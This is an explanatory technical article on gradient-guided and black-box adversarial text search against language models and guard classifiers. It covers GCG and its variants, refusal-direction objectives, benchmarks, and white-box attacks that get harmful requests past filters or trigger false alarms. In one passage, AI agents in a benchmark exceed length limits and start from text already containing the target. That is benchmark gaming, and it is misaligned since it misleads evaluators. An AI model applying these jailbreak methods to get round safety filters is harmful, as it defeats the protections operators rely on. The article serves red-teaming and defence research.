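*HotFlip* uses a beam search to combine several changes, keeping a few partial solutions at each step instead of one. It recomputes the gradient after each change but ranks the changes only by their estimated effects.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, added an exact check to the gradient estimate. They looked for short token sequences that change a model's prediction when attached to any input, the textual counterpart of a universal perturbation. Their program averages the gradient over a batch of inputs to estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary, then passes the best few for each position to a beam search that uses the true loss. Three added words lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks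 for Natural Language Processing* (2021), describes this hybrid as combining the speed of the gradient with the accuracy of direct checking.

The same search has uses besides attacks. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used it to find out what language models had already learned. It turned tasks into sentences with a blank and searched for extra tokens that made the model fill the blank correctly. For one position at a time, it shortlists *k* tokens by gradient, runs the model once with each, and keeps the best. *AutoPrompt*'s formula omits *e*<sub>old</sub>, which is the same for every replacement at a given position and so doesn't affect their ranking.

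GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, considers all positions at every step:

1. Run one backward pass to get the gradient at each replaceable position.
2. At each position, shortlist the *k* tokens with the best estimated effects.
3. Draw a random sample of swaps from these shortlists, each changing one token.
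4. Run the model on every sampled version and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the version with the lowest loss, and repeat.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 possible single swaps. Zou and colleagues shortlist 256 tokens per position, or 5,120 swaps, and test 512 of them. Each step therefore tests fewer than one in a thousand of the possible swaps, and the best swap on the shortlists has about a one-in-ten chance of being tested. The search then keeps the best tested version without comparing it with the current text, so the loss can rise if none of the tested versions is an improvement.

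*AutoPrompt* would use the same 512 evaluations on a single position, where there may be little to gain. Zou and colleagues think this seemingly minor difference is important to GCG's better results.

To find one addition that works for many prompts, the program limits the length of each prompt's gradient to 1 and adds the gradients. The limit stops a few prompts with steep slopes from dominating the shortlist. Like the mean gradient, this sum keeps the signs, so the gradients of two prompts that need opposite changes cancel. The program starts with one prompt and adds the next only when the current text works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than using all the prompts from the start.

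The search operates on token numbers, which must then be converted to text. A tokeniser may split that text differently, for example by merging the tokens "kit" and "chen" into "kitchen". The model then receives a different input from the one the search evaluated. *Claudini* (2026), in which AI agents write and test new search algorithms, excludes sequences with this problem from its random test targets.

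### How reliable is the shortlist?

The gradient is poor at ranking the tokens it shortlists. At every tenth step of a 100-step search, *Faster-GCG* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of the top 64 candidates with their ranking by true loss. Agreement, measured on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones, was 0.044. It rose to 0.285 with a penalty on tokens far from the current one. But all 64 candidates had already passed the gradient's selection, so the low figure does not show how well the gradient separates them from the rest of the vocabulary.

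In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) examined a wider range of tokens while searching for text that strongly activates a chosen direction in a model's activation space, to learn which concept the direction represents. Among the gradient's top 1,024 tokens, those with better ranks were hardly more likely to improve the result, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks. In a random sample of the whole vocabulary, better-ranked tokens were more likely to improve the result. Some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, ranked very poorly.

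The gradient therefore only narrows down the candidate swaps, and the search picks among them by computing the exact loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) exploits this by replacing the backward pass with a prediction of the gradient, which takes less compute. The prediction can be somewhat wrong because the search still uses the true loss to choose which swap to keep.

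Exact evaluation doesn't help when every single-token swap makes the score worse. Suppose the search is minimizing a score that starts at 1, rises to 2 if either of two tokens changes, and falls to 0 if both change. A search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements never finds the pair. GCG can find it only by first accepting a worse score. Cardoso and colleagues found that repeated GCG runs from the same starting prompt often reached very different activations. The median gap between the best and worst runs was 20% of the highest activation found in a large collection of ordinary text.

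A test in *Claudini* shows how much a local search can miss. Each method could freely choose 15 tokens to make a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens. This can be done, for instance, by instructing the model to repeat the ten tokens. Yet the best earlier method still had a loss of 1.41 after extensive tuning. A loss of 0 would mean that the model was certain to produce the ten tokens. Only one of the AI agents came up with such an instruction.

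Changing many tokens at once can help a search that is stuck. Akar (2026) used a variant of GCG in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* to find a suffix, a string of tokens added after the prompt, that makes a model answer in German. Halfway through one set of runs, a larger model rewrote the unreadable suffix as fluent text, and the search continued from there. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the share of new prompts answered in German from 73.3% to 96.7%. The final loss was about the same, so it did not capture why the rewritten text worked better. These figures come from 30 prompts and a single random seed, and rewriting the suffix generally made results worse when the goal was to prevent refusals.

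### Soft tokens and rounding

Another approach is to let the search leave the vocabulary and return to it at the end. At each position, the program keeps a weight *p<sub>v</sub>* for every token *v*, with the weights adding up to 1, and gives the model the mixture

$$\tilde e=\sum_v p_v\,e_v$$

instead of a real token's embedding. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust all the positions together in small steps. When it finishes, the program rounds each mixture to the token with the largest weight.

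Rounding can undo everything the search achieved. Take the score (*e* − 1)<sup>2</sup> again, but suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, at *e* = 0 and *e* = 3. A mixture of two-thirds of the first and one-third of the second gives *e* = 1 and a perfect score of 0. The first token has the larger weight, so rounding returns *e* = 0 and a score of 1, which is where the search began. Rounding causes a further problem when there are 20 positions, because the search fits each mixture to the other 19 and rounding changes those as well.

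Akar measured this loss by replacing the suffix with soft tokens, which are vectors that can be adjusted freely. The table gives the share of 30 prompts that the models answered in German. The search tried to reproduce the effect of a "German" steering vector on the activations, and strength is the number by which that vector was multiplied.

| Model and strength | Soft tokens | Real tokens |
|---|---|---|
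| Gemma 2 2B, strength 1 | 96.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, strength 2 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, strength 1 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, strength 2 | 70.0% | 96.7% |

Akar found the real tokens with a discrete search. When Akar instead rounded each soft token to the nearest real one, the models gave no German answers. In the last row, the soft tokens did worse than the real ones because Qwen often returned an empty reply. Akar suspects that the steering vector was too strong at that setting and pushed the activations to extreme values. If so, the real tokens may have done better because they matched a bad target less closely.

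Some methods try to reduce the damage by rounding during the search. PEZ (2023) keeps a continuous vector at each position but rounds it to a real token before every run of the model. It computes the gradient at the real tokens and uses that gradient to update the continuous vectors, so the search never relies on the score of an input that can't be typed.

A different remedy is to make the mixtures gradually purer. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, do this in a method called Soft-GCG, which computes the weights at each position as

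$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\varphi+g}{\tau}\right)$$

Here φ holds one adjustable number per token, *g* is random noise that helps the search try different tokens, and τ is a temperature that falls during the run. If two tokens have φ values of 1 and 0 and there is no noise, a temperature of 2 gives them weights of 0.62 and 0.38. At a temperature of 0.1, the first token has more than 99.99% of the weight, so rounding the mixture to that token changes it very little. But a small change in φ then moves the weights about 260 times less than at a temperature of 2, so the search must choose most tokens earlier, while the weight is still spread among them.

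The evidence on whether this works is mixed. Zou and colleagues tested PEZ and GBDA, an earlier method that uses the same kind of noisy mixture, on making a model produce an exact text. After 500 steps on one model, PEZ and GBDA had losses of 2.3 and 2.9 respectively, compared with 0.1 for GCG, and neither produced an exact match. Cakar and colleagues report that Soft-GCG was about 33 times as fast as GCG and at least as successful, but they counted any reply without certain refusal phrases as a success, which is a much easier test than an exact match. The number of adjustable values grows with the vocabulary, so twenty positions need 640,000 values for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but more than five million for Gemma 3's 262,000.

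### Choosing what to optimise

All of these searches try to lower a number, and for a safety classifier the obvious choice is its own score. But a search that uses only this score can lower it by making the text harmless. The search has found a harm the classifier misses only if the altered text is still harmful. Wallace and colleagues faced the same problem with film reviews and barred words that express an opinion, because adding "amazing" to a negative review changes what the review says. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a word to be replaced only by a similar word that was the same part of speech. Under these rules, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

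A chatbot that refuses in words has no such score, so most attacks try to force a particular output. If the desired output consists of the tokens *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t<sub>T</sub>*, the loss is

$$L(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i\mid x,t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole output is 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02.

Zou and colleagues searched for text that makes a model begin its reply by agreeing to the request and restating it. They expected that a model that starts this way will usually continue. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because a model could comply in many other ways, and each request would need its own answer. Specifying only the first word would be too loose, since the search might find text that makes the model drop the original request and agree to something else. With the agreeing opening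 as the target, GCG found text that got several chatbots to comply with requests they normally refuse, including some chatbots not used in the search.

For a guard model with a one-word verdict, forcing the output and lowering the score are equivalent objectives. If only the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" matter, the loss for a "safe" verdict is log(1 + *e<sup>s</sup>*), where *s* is the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit. This loss falls whenever *s* falls, so both objectives rank all inputs in the same order. The searches in *Claudini* forced the verdict of an open-weight guard model this way and often got harmful requests past it.

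### Objectives in activation space

A model can agree in its first sentence and then give a useless answer, so the opening of a reply is only a stand-in for the rest. Cakar and colleagues therefore targeted Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. They kept GCG's search but changed its loss to the squared component of the activations along this direction, which requires no target text. They also hoped that a direction averaged over many prompts would generalise better than a single opening.

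Four of their versions differ in where they measure the component. "Single" uses one layer and one token, "layer" uses all tokens at one layer, "token" uses one token at all layers, and "all" uses every token at every layer. "Negative" uses the same place as "single" but is meant to push the component below zero. They optimised a suffix for each version on Llama 2 7B for 200 steps and tested it on new harmful requests. The table gives the share of replies that contained none of the listed refusal phrases, and the shares that two classifiers, Llama Guard and one from HarmBench, labelled harmful.

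| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG, forced opening | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Negative | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Single | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| All | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed inside the model | 98% | 54% | 62% |

Four of the five new objectives beat GCG on the phrase list, and the fifth, "token", equalled it. On the two classifiers, the new objectives showed almost no gain. The phrase list is a weak test, because 39% of the replies to unaltered requests passed it although neither classifier labelled any of them harmful.

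Cakar and colleagues conclude that suppressing refusal everywhere works better than targeting one place, and suggest that refusal may be spread across the layers. "All" scores higher than "single" on the phrase list and Llama Guard, but lower on HarmBench. Each method has only one suffix, so gaps of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The bottom row shows that the direction strongly influences refusal in this model, but the searches evidently did not find text that has the same effect as removing the direction. This may be because nothing in the new loss preserves the request. A suffix that confuses the model about what the user wants could also reduce the refusal component, and the reply would be neither a refusal nor harmful.

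Akar's objective is stricter. It records the activations *t* that a steering vector produces at four layers, and searches for a suffix *x* that minimises

$$\sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{\text{positions}}\lVert a(x)-t\rVert^2$$

where *a*(*x*) are the activations with the suffix and no steering. The positions are those of the fixed tokens that the chat format inserts between the user's text and the reply, which are the same for every prompt.

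For German, this worked better than forcing an opening sentence in German, raising the success rate from 36.7% to 86.7% on Gemma 2 2B and from 83.3% to 96.7% on Qwen3 1.7B. Part of the gain may come from the choice of opening sentence, since Akar tried only one. An earlier method that matches the angle of the activations but not their length reached at most 53.3% on Gemma.

The result for refusals was much weaker. The number of replies to 22 requests that HarmBench's classifier judged harmful rose from 3 to 6 on Gemma but fell from 11 to 9 on Qwen. The steering vector's own limited effect explains some of this. Direct steering of Gemma's activations at the same positions produced German answers to 90% of prompts, but harmful replies to only 50% of requests. A suffix that imitates the vector is unlikely to do much better than the vector itself.

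Mishra and colleagues proved that prompts almost never reproduce steered activations exactly. Akar's German results show that an approximate match can be enough to reproduce the behaviour. Akar also derived a direction from the suffixes by averaging the changes in activations they caused on 30 prompts. Adding twice this average to Gemma's activations, without any suffix, produced German answers to 80% of the same prompts.

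## Does gradient-guided text search beat random and greedy search?

In a 2026 benchmark that gave every method the same computation, the best gradient-guided searches came much closer to their targets than any search without gradients, but some gradient methods did no better than random search. On easier tasks, such as lowering a moderation classifier's score, random and greedy search can be enough.

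### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing search methods by their number of steps is misleading because the computation each step uses differs between methods. For a model with *N* parameters, evaluating a text of *T* tokens takes one forward pass, or about 2*NT* arithmetic operations. The backward pass that gives the gradient takes another 4*NT*, so computing a gradient takes about as much computation as evaluating three texts.

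A GCG step with 512 candidates takes as much compute as 515 evaluations, while a relaxation step that computes one gradient takes only as much as three. Comparing methods after 500 steps each, as Zou and colleagues did, therefore tends to favour GCG. The benchmark in *Claudini* counts operations instead of steps, including those in the backward passes.

A fair comparison also requires the same text length and comparable starting points for each method. A longer text gives a search more tokens to choose, and a good starting text can make most of the search unnecessary. In *Claudini*, one AI agent exceeded the length limit, tried many random seeds and restarted from its own earlier results, which lowered the loss on its practice target but didn't help on new targets. Another agent started from a text that already contained the target. It reached a test loss of 0.04 without improving the search,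 and the researchers left that variant out of the main comparison.

All methods must pursue the same objective, too, since some objectives, such as avoiding refusal phrases, are much easier than others.

Finally, search methods must be compared on requests that weren't used in the optimisation, because the ranking can change. In one experiment, researchers optimised text on a single request to a guard model and then tried it on 40 others. Of three established methods, *TAO-Attack* had the lowest loss on the first request, 0.01, and the highest on the others, 1.23. I-GCG, a refinement of GCG that adjusts the gradient before using it, had a loss of 0.02 on the first request and 0.91 on the others.

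### Thirty-three optimisers on random targets

The main benchmark uses the task from the last section, in which a method chooses 15 tokens to make a model produce ten random ones. Each run could use up to 10<sup>17</sup> operations. For a model with seven billion parameters, this allows about 290,000 evaluations, or about 555 steps of GCG with 512 candidates each.

The table shows the mean loss over five models with two to eight billion parameters, and the range of the models' averages. Lower loss is better. PGD and ADC are relaxation methods, like GBDA and PEZ. LLS is the best method that doesn't use gradients.

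| Method | Kind of search | Mean loss | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | Gradient shortlist, exact evaluation | 3.43 | 2.05–4.89 |
| GCG | Gradient shortlist, exact evaluation | 4.43 | 1.78–7.62 |
| PGD | Relaxation | 4.44 | 1.88–7.12 |
| ADC | Relaxation | 4.47 | 0.27–8.62 |
| AutoPrompt | Gradient shortlist, exact evaluation | 9.24 | 6.47–13.87 |
| LLS | No gradients | 10.51 | 8.43–14.76 |
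| GBDA | Relaxation | 11.01 | 7.08–13.36 |
| PEZ | Relaxation | 11.21 | 3.66–17.12 |
| PRS | Random search | 12.33 | 9.62–17.45 |
| BEAST | Beam search | 13.58 | 10.94–17.98 |
| Best-of-N | Random changes | 15.73 | 12.42–20.62 |

Llama 2 gives a sense of scale, because its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If the model gave all of them the same probability, the loss would be 10.4 per target token. GCG reached 4.15 on this model, random search 9.82 and Best-of-N 13.59. (A loss can exceed 10.4 when the model confidently expects other tokens.)

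The size of these figures suggests that they are averages per token. If so, random search barely improved on a uniform guess, and GCG raised the typical probability of a target token to about 1.6%. Even that is usually too low for the model to produce all ten tokens, so the benchmark mostly measures progress towards the target.

The gradient takes up less than 1% of GCG's computation, so dropping it would allow almost no extra evaluations. Using it lets GCG test better candidates. Suppose that one random swap in 5,000 lowers the loss. With 290,000 evaluations, random search would find about 57 improvements. If the gradient's shortlist raised the proportion to one in 500, about 64% of GCG's steps would include a helpful swap, giving roughly 355 improvements for the same computation. The gradient helps most when helpful swaps are rare.

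GCG and its close relatives had the eight lowest losses among the established methods. They use gradients to propose swaps and exact evaluation to choose among them, and gradients helped most consistently when used this way. AutoPrompt also does both, but it evaluates swaps at only one position per step, and its loss was twice GCG's. This supports Zou and colleagues' view that considering every position matters.

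A more accurate ranking of candidates does not guarantee a lower loss either. The distance penalty in *Faster-GCG* had brought the gradient's ranking closer to the true one, but the method's mean loss here was 10.83.

Rounding doesn't have to ruin a relaxation. PGD and ADC both move through mixtures of tokens, yet they matched GCG. ADC gradually narrows each mixture down to one token. Methods that an AI agent built mainly from ADC had the lowest mean loss, 1.85, but the results depend heavily on the model. One of these methods had a loss of 0.27 on Qwen 2.5 7B, where GCG had 7.62, but it was slightly worse than GCG on Llama 2.

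Gradient-guided search does not always beat random search. GBDA and PEZ did only slightly better than random search on average, and both did worse on Llama 3 8B. Three other gradient methods did worse than even Best-of-N, with losses of about 16 to 18.

### The effects of tuning and of removing parts

Tuning the settings improved some methods about as much as a new algorithm might. The researchers used a standard tuning program to try 100 combinations of settings for each of 25 methods, all on Qwen 2.5 7B. Tuning lowered GCG's mean loss over the five models from 4.43 to 3.26, which matches *TAO-Attack* without tuning. I-GCG's loss fell from 3.43 to 2.51. If a paper compares its own tuned method with GCG's default settings, the improvement it reports may therefore come from tuning.

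Tuning on one model can also raise the loss on others. ADC's loss on Qwen fell from 8.62 to 5.24, but it rose on all four other models, so the mean went up from 4.47 to 6.03.

The researchers tuned only the methods that had ranked highest without tuning, which excluded random search, beam search and Best-of-N. These three might have done better with tuning, but it probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Among the 12 tuned methods with reported results on new targets, tuning improved mean loss by at most 1.5, while random search trailed GCG by 7.9.

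A more serious limitation is that the researchers removed method components that work only in attacks on safety training. Random search lost its hand-written prompt template, its prepared starting texts and the judge used to decide when to stop. The original Best-of-N tries many independent random changes and needs only one to succeed, but here it had to improve a single text bit by bit. One of the bottom-ranked gradient methods lost two of the three terms in its objective. *Claudini* warns that a low rank doesn't mean a method is weak at the task it was made for.

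### Where search without gradients does well

Random search has done much better when used with its template. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used the two together to break the safety training of leading chatbots. The benchmark's figure of 12.33 is for the search alone, so the two results don't conflict. Much of the attack's strength therefore seems to have come from the template and the starting texts, but confirming this would require testing the attack with and without each part.

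Greedy search can also work with queries alone. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) report that such a search got harmful text past two moderation classifiers in nearly all cases.

They also measured how much the gradient contributes by testing several versions of GCG on a different task, making Vicuna 7B, an open-weight chatbot, produce given strings exactly. They first changed GCG to try one swap at each position, then concentrate on the position where the swap helped most. With gradients, this version needed about half as many evaluations as the original GCG for the same success rate, and it still beat the original by about 30% when the gradients were removed.

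If both figures are numbers of evaluations, the search needed about one and a half times as many without the gradient. That increase is small compared with the gap in *Claudini*, and Hayase and colleagues call the gradient "a rather weak signal".

The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Ordinary strings contain words that a model already tends to put together, so many swaps may bring the search closer to them. Ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 are far harder, since specifying them takes about 150 bits.

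A guard model's verdict is a single bit, and a great many texts could produce it. If one random swap in 20 lowers a classifier's score, random search finds improvements easily and a gradient-based shortlist adds little. The benchmark on random tokens therefore probably overstates how much gradients help an attacker against a safety classifier. However, the result from Hayase and colleagues comes from one fairly old model, and no experiment has compared the two kinds of search across many guard models.

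Someone who can't get the target's gradients can still use a similar model to shortlist candidate texts. Hayase and colleagues tried this with 574 strings, using the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna as the local model and the 7-billion-parameter version as the target. None of the texts they optimised entirely on the local model worked on the target. When they used the local model only to choose candidates and evaluated those on the target, they succeeded with 38.8% of the strings. The local model helped to choose candidates but couldn't replace the target, so exact evaluation mattered here too.

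Random search doesn't always help against a guard model. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) added suffixes found by random search to hand-written jailbreaks and tested them on three guards, including their own. The change in the share that passed ranged from a 9-point fall to a 3-point rise. The researchers suggest that a suffix has less influence when the guard's long instructions surround it. If the search ran without those instructions, it optimised a different function from the one that made the decisions, and a search on the complete input might do better.

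Search that uses queries instead of gradients also allows more freedom in choosing candidates. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) have a language model rephrase a text, using instructions based on tasks such as simplification that should preserve its meaning. Their program splits each rephrasing into small changes, and a beam search combines these until the classifier changes its decision. They also limit the number of queries, as a social media platform might.

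Every candidate in this search comes from a fluent rephrasing, whereas a gradient shortlist may contain any token in the vocabulary. A gradient could still help rank the rephrasings, but it can't show whether they mean the same as the original, so the researchers also assessed some of the texts by hand.

### Estimating a gradient from queries

A person with black-box access can also estimate the gradient itself. If the classifier returns a score *s*, two queries give the slope along any direction *u*:

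$$g^{\top}u\approx\frac{s(x+\tau u)-s(x)}{\tau}$$

where τ is a small step. For the probe with gradient (3, −4), a step of 0.01 along the first coordinate raises the score by 0.03, and the same step along the second lowers it by 0.04. Dividing both changes by 0.01 recovers the gradient.

This takes one query per coordinate plus one for the starting point. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so its full gradient takes 3,073 queries. A cheaper way is to measure the slope along *N* random directions, multiply each direction by its slope, and add up the results. In *n* dimensions, the sum has a typical cosine similarity with the true gradient of

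$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N+n}}$$

which is 0.25 for 200 directions and 3,072 coordinates, compared with about 1/55 for a single random direction.

If the classifier returns only its decision, a small step usually doesn't change it, so the formula gives zero. *Less is More*, by Garcia, Chen and colleagues, describes how attacks on image classifiers avoid this problem. These attacks replace the score with the distance the image must move along a direction *v* before the decision changes. They find this distance by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary. Ten queries narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length.

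The program then looks for a better direction by changing *v* slightly. One query at the old distance shows whether the boundary is nearer in the new direction, because if it is, the decision there will have changed. The program therefore doesn't have to measure the new distance precisely.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, describe a method called Sign-OPT that typically does this for 200 random changes at every step. It adds up the changes, with a minus sign for those that brought the boundary nearer, and uses the sum as its estimate of the distance's gradient. It then moves *v* against this estimate to shorten the distance. For small steps and many dimensions, the expected cosine similarity is about

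$$\sqrt{\frac{2N}{\pi n}}$$

With 200 directions, this is 0.20 for the small image, not much worse than the estimate from scores. It is 0.03 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 coordinates. Matching the small image's accuracy takes about 49 times as many queries, because the number of queries must grow in proportion to *n*.

As with the 819 random directions in the 20-token prompt example, combining the answers works much better than keeping only the best direction. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for how many random patterns of plus and minus signs are enough to find one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 to the gradient. For a 50% chance with the small image, the formula gives about 15 trillion if its unknown constant is 1. This is an upper limit, and a normal approximation gives about 46 million. Sign-OPT's 200 answers should give a similarity of 0.2, because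 each answer contributes to the sum even if its own direction is poor.

A rough estimate of the gradient can still be useful. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks succeeded on more than 70% of images after recovering the gradient's signs for only the most important 20% to 30% of coordinates.

They also show that a greedy search over signs can approach the sign pattern of the gradient without estimating slopes. The search starts by moving every pixel in the same direction, then tries reversing the direction for half of the image, then for quarters, and so on, keeping each reversal that brings the boundary nearer. Using large blocks takes fewer queries but can miss opposite slopes within a block. If two pixels have slopes of 3 and −4, increasing both changes the score at a rate of −1, while increasing the first and decreasing the second changes it at a rate of 7.

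Estimating fewer coordinates also saves queries. If all the pixels in each 4-by-4 block change together, the small image has 192 coordinates instead of 3,072. The estimate from 200 decisions then has an expected similarity of about 0.63 with the part of the gradient that these blocks can represent, but it misses the rest.

A random set of 192 dimensions would contain only a quarter of the gradient's length, so the overall similarity would be 0.16, worse than the 0.20 without reducing the dimensions. Blocks help if neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, as they seem to in real images. Garcia and colleagues report that learning suitable blocks during the attack about doubled the success rate of a leading decision-only method. An active subspace computed from a similar classifier could serve the same purpose if the two classifiers are sensitive to the same directions.

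Little of this carries over to text, where the smallest change a user can make is to replace, add or remove a token or character. A query that tests such a change measures its effect exactly, so estimating the gradient from queries becomes a form of greedy search.

### People with a highlighting tool

Gradients can also guide a person's search. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which a character gets injured. They then paid contractors to write continuations that included an injury but that the classifier would accept, and timed them with and without a gradient-based tool.

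The tool highlighted the tokens whose embeddings had the largest gradients, meaning those where a small change could affect the score most. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool listed plausible replacements from a language model, starting with the one that lowered the score most.

The table gives the average minutes per successful example, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The second classifier had received further training on earlier successful examples.

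| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After further training | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

The tool reduced the time by 35% on the first classifier and by 41% on the second. The intervals don't overlap for either classifier, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment can't show how much of the time saved came from gradients, because the contractors always had both functions or neither. The length of a gradient indicates where to change the text, but not which replacement would help. The sorted list ranks replacements by exact evaluation, and could have saved time even without the highlighting. Together, the two functions resemble GCG, with a person making the final choice.

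A contractor can also check that the altered text still describes an injury, which automatic searches do badly. Other contractors then confirmed the examples. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, while Ziegler and colleagues used the tool to construct examples with more direct injuries. They attribute this difference partly to using different strategies.

### Choosing a search

The methods have different requirements and miss different filter failures, so a tester has reason to use more than one.

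| Kind of search | Access | Cost | Strength | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient shortlist with exact evaluation | Weights and gradients | Often hundreds of evaluations and one backward pass per step | Most consistent on exact targets | Swaps that help only in combination |
| Relaxation | Weights and gradients | As little as one forward and one backward pass per step | Adjusts all positions together | Gains that disappear in rounding |
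| Random search | Scores | One query per attempt | Simple, and effective from a good starting text | Rare improvements |
| Greedy or beam search by queries | Scores | One query per candidate | Can use candidates that preserve meaning | Changes that nobody proposed as candidates |
| Local shortlist with queries to the target | Scores and a similar model | Local computation and fewer queries | Needs no gradients from the target | Weaknesses that the local model doesn't share |
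| Gradient estimation | Scores or decisions, on continuous inputs | Often hundreds of queries per step | Can work from decisions alone | Text, and directions outside a reduced space |
| People with a highlighting tool | Scores and gradients | 13 to 26 minutes per example in the injury experiment | Can check that the text is still harmful | Failures on text that no person would write |

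## What have these searches shown about safety filters?

Searches with full access to a filter have found many harmful inputs that it misses and many harmless ones that it rejects. These inputs rarely work on unrelated filters, and a harmful prompt that gets past a filter may not produce a harmful answer. Filters also make many mistakes on unoptimised text, and gradients reveal little about those.

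### Missed harm under white-box search

*Claudini* reports a 2026 white-box test of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight guard model from OpenAI. In that test, the best published optimiser got 48% of 40 held-out harmful queries past the filter, while an optimiser written by an AI agent got 80% through.

With only 40 queries, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 33% to 63% for the first figure and 65% to 90% for the second. The 80% is also slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the agent's best version by its score on these same queries. But a second, independent run by an agent reached 75%, so the advantage over published methods is probably real.

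For an open-weight filter, such a figure describes what a determined attacker can do in private. Anyone can download the weights and search for as long as they like, and the operator never sees the failed attempts. Operators who run the published model unchanged should therefore assume that people can find inputs it misses. If they have retrained the model or changed its instructions, the same inputs may not get past it. The figure doesn't estimate how many harmful prompts would get through from ordinary users, who don't optimise their text with gradients.

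The result doesn't show how a closed filter would fare. Outsiders can't compute its gradients, and the provider can watch for suspicious series of queries. The filter may also have different training data, hidden instructions or a second filter behind it. Its decisions could still be as fragile, since hiding the weights makes the search harder without changing the function. Its developer could check by running the same white-box search.

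Smaller classifiers can be fragile too. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) ran GCG on 100 prompts against a classifier built on DeBERTa, a language model used mainly for classification, and changed 47 decisions from unsafe to safe. Leong also reports that ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded against fine-tuned safety classifiers only 1% of the time, and repeated rewriting by a language model 3.3% of the time, although the rewriting had a reduced budget. Testing with only those two methods would have made the classifiers seem robust.

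### Harmless inputs that a filter rejects

A search can also push a harmless input's score over the threshold. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* on four guard models that assess an image together with a text request. They used 200 photographs of everyday scenes and limited how far the search could change each colour value on its 0–255 scale. They then paired the altered images with realistic requests that the search had not used.

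The four guards rejected between 75.6% and 85.9% of the images with changes of up to 16 units, and between 70.4% and 80.6% with changes of up to 8 units. Llama Guard 3 Vision also rejected at least 75% of the altered images when it received them without any text. When the search targeted the violent crime label, the same guard applied that label to 80.6% of the harmless images. Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, based on example images and a computed measure of similarity.

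The unaltered images had a false alarm rate of at most 0.4%. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which examines how much of a system's refusing comes from the guard, points out that this rate is low because of the experiment's design. Shi and colleagues removed images that Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged at the start, and replaced any request that caused a false alarm with a clean image. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the altered pixels well, but it doesn't measure how often these guards reject ordinary images.

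In other tests, ordinary false alarm rates for text varied widely. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.83%. A guard in *0%, 45%, or 99%* blocked 76% to 81% of harmless requests that were deliberately difficult to classify. Zhang and Xiong's *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had already reported a white-box attack that induced false alarms on text, making Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of user requests.

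Attackers can deny people a service by inducing false alarms, even while all its computers are working normally. In the scenario that Shi and colleagues describe, someone posts altered photographs online, other people download them, and an image editor's guard then rejects those people's requests. The users have done nothing wrong and can't see the alterations.

Suppose the editor receives a million requests a day and its guard normally rejects 0.5% of them by mistake, which is 5,000 false alarms. If 1% of requests contain altered photographs and the guard rejects 80% of those, that adds about 8,000 more. The operator could raise the guard's threshold to reduce false alarms, but the guard would then miss more harmful requests. Shi and colleagues also warn that frustrated users may switch the guard off.

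They didn't test whether anyone could spread altered images that widely. But ordinary image processing might not stop the attack. After JPEG compression, which many websites apply, the success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision fell only from 78.4% to 71.2%. The attack needs the guard's weights, so it mainly threatens services that use a published guard model.

### Failures that need no gradient

Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts without using gradient search. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate, but its score fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

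These two figures are not directly comparable because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. This difference alone gives a guard that calls nearly everything safe a much better score on the public set. Young also reports each guard's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, so we can estimate how many harmful prompts it caught in each set.

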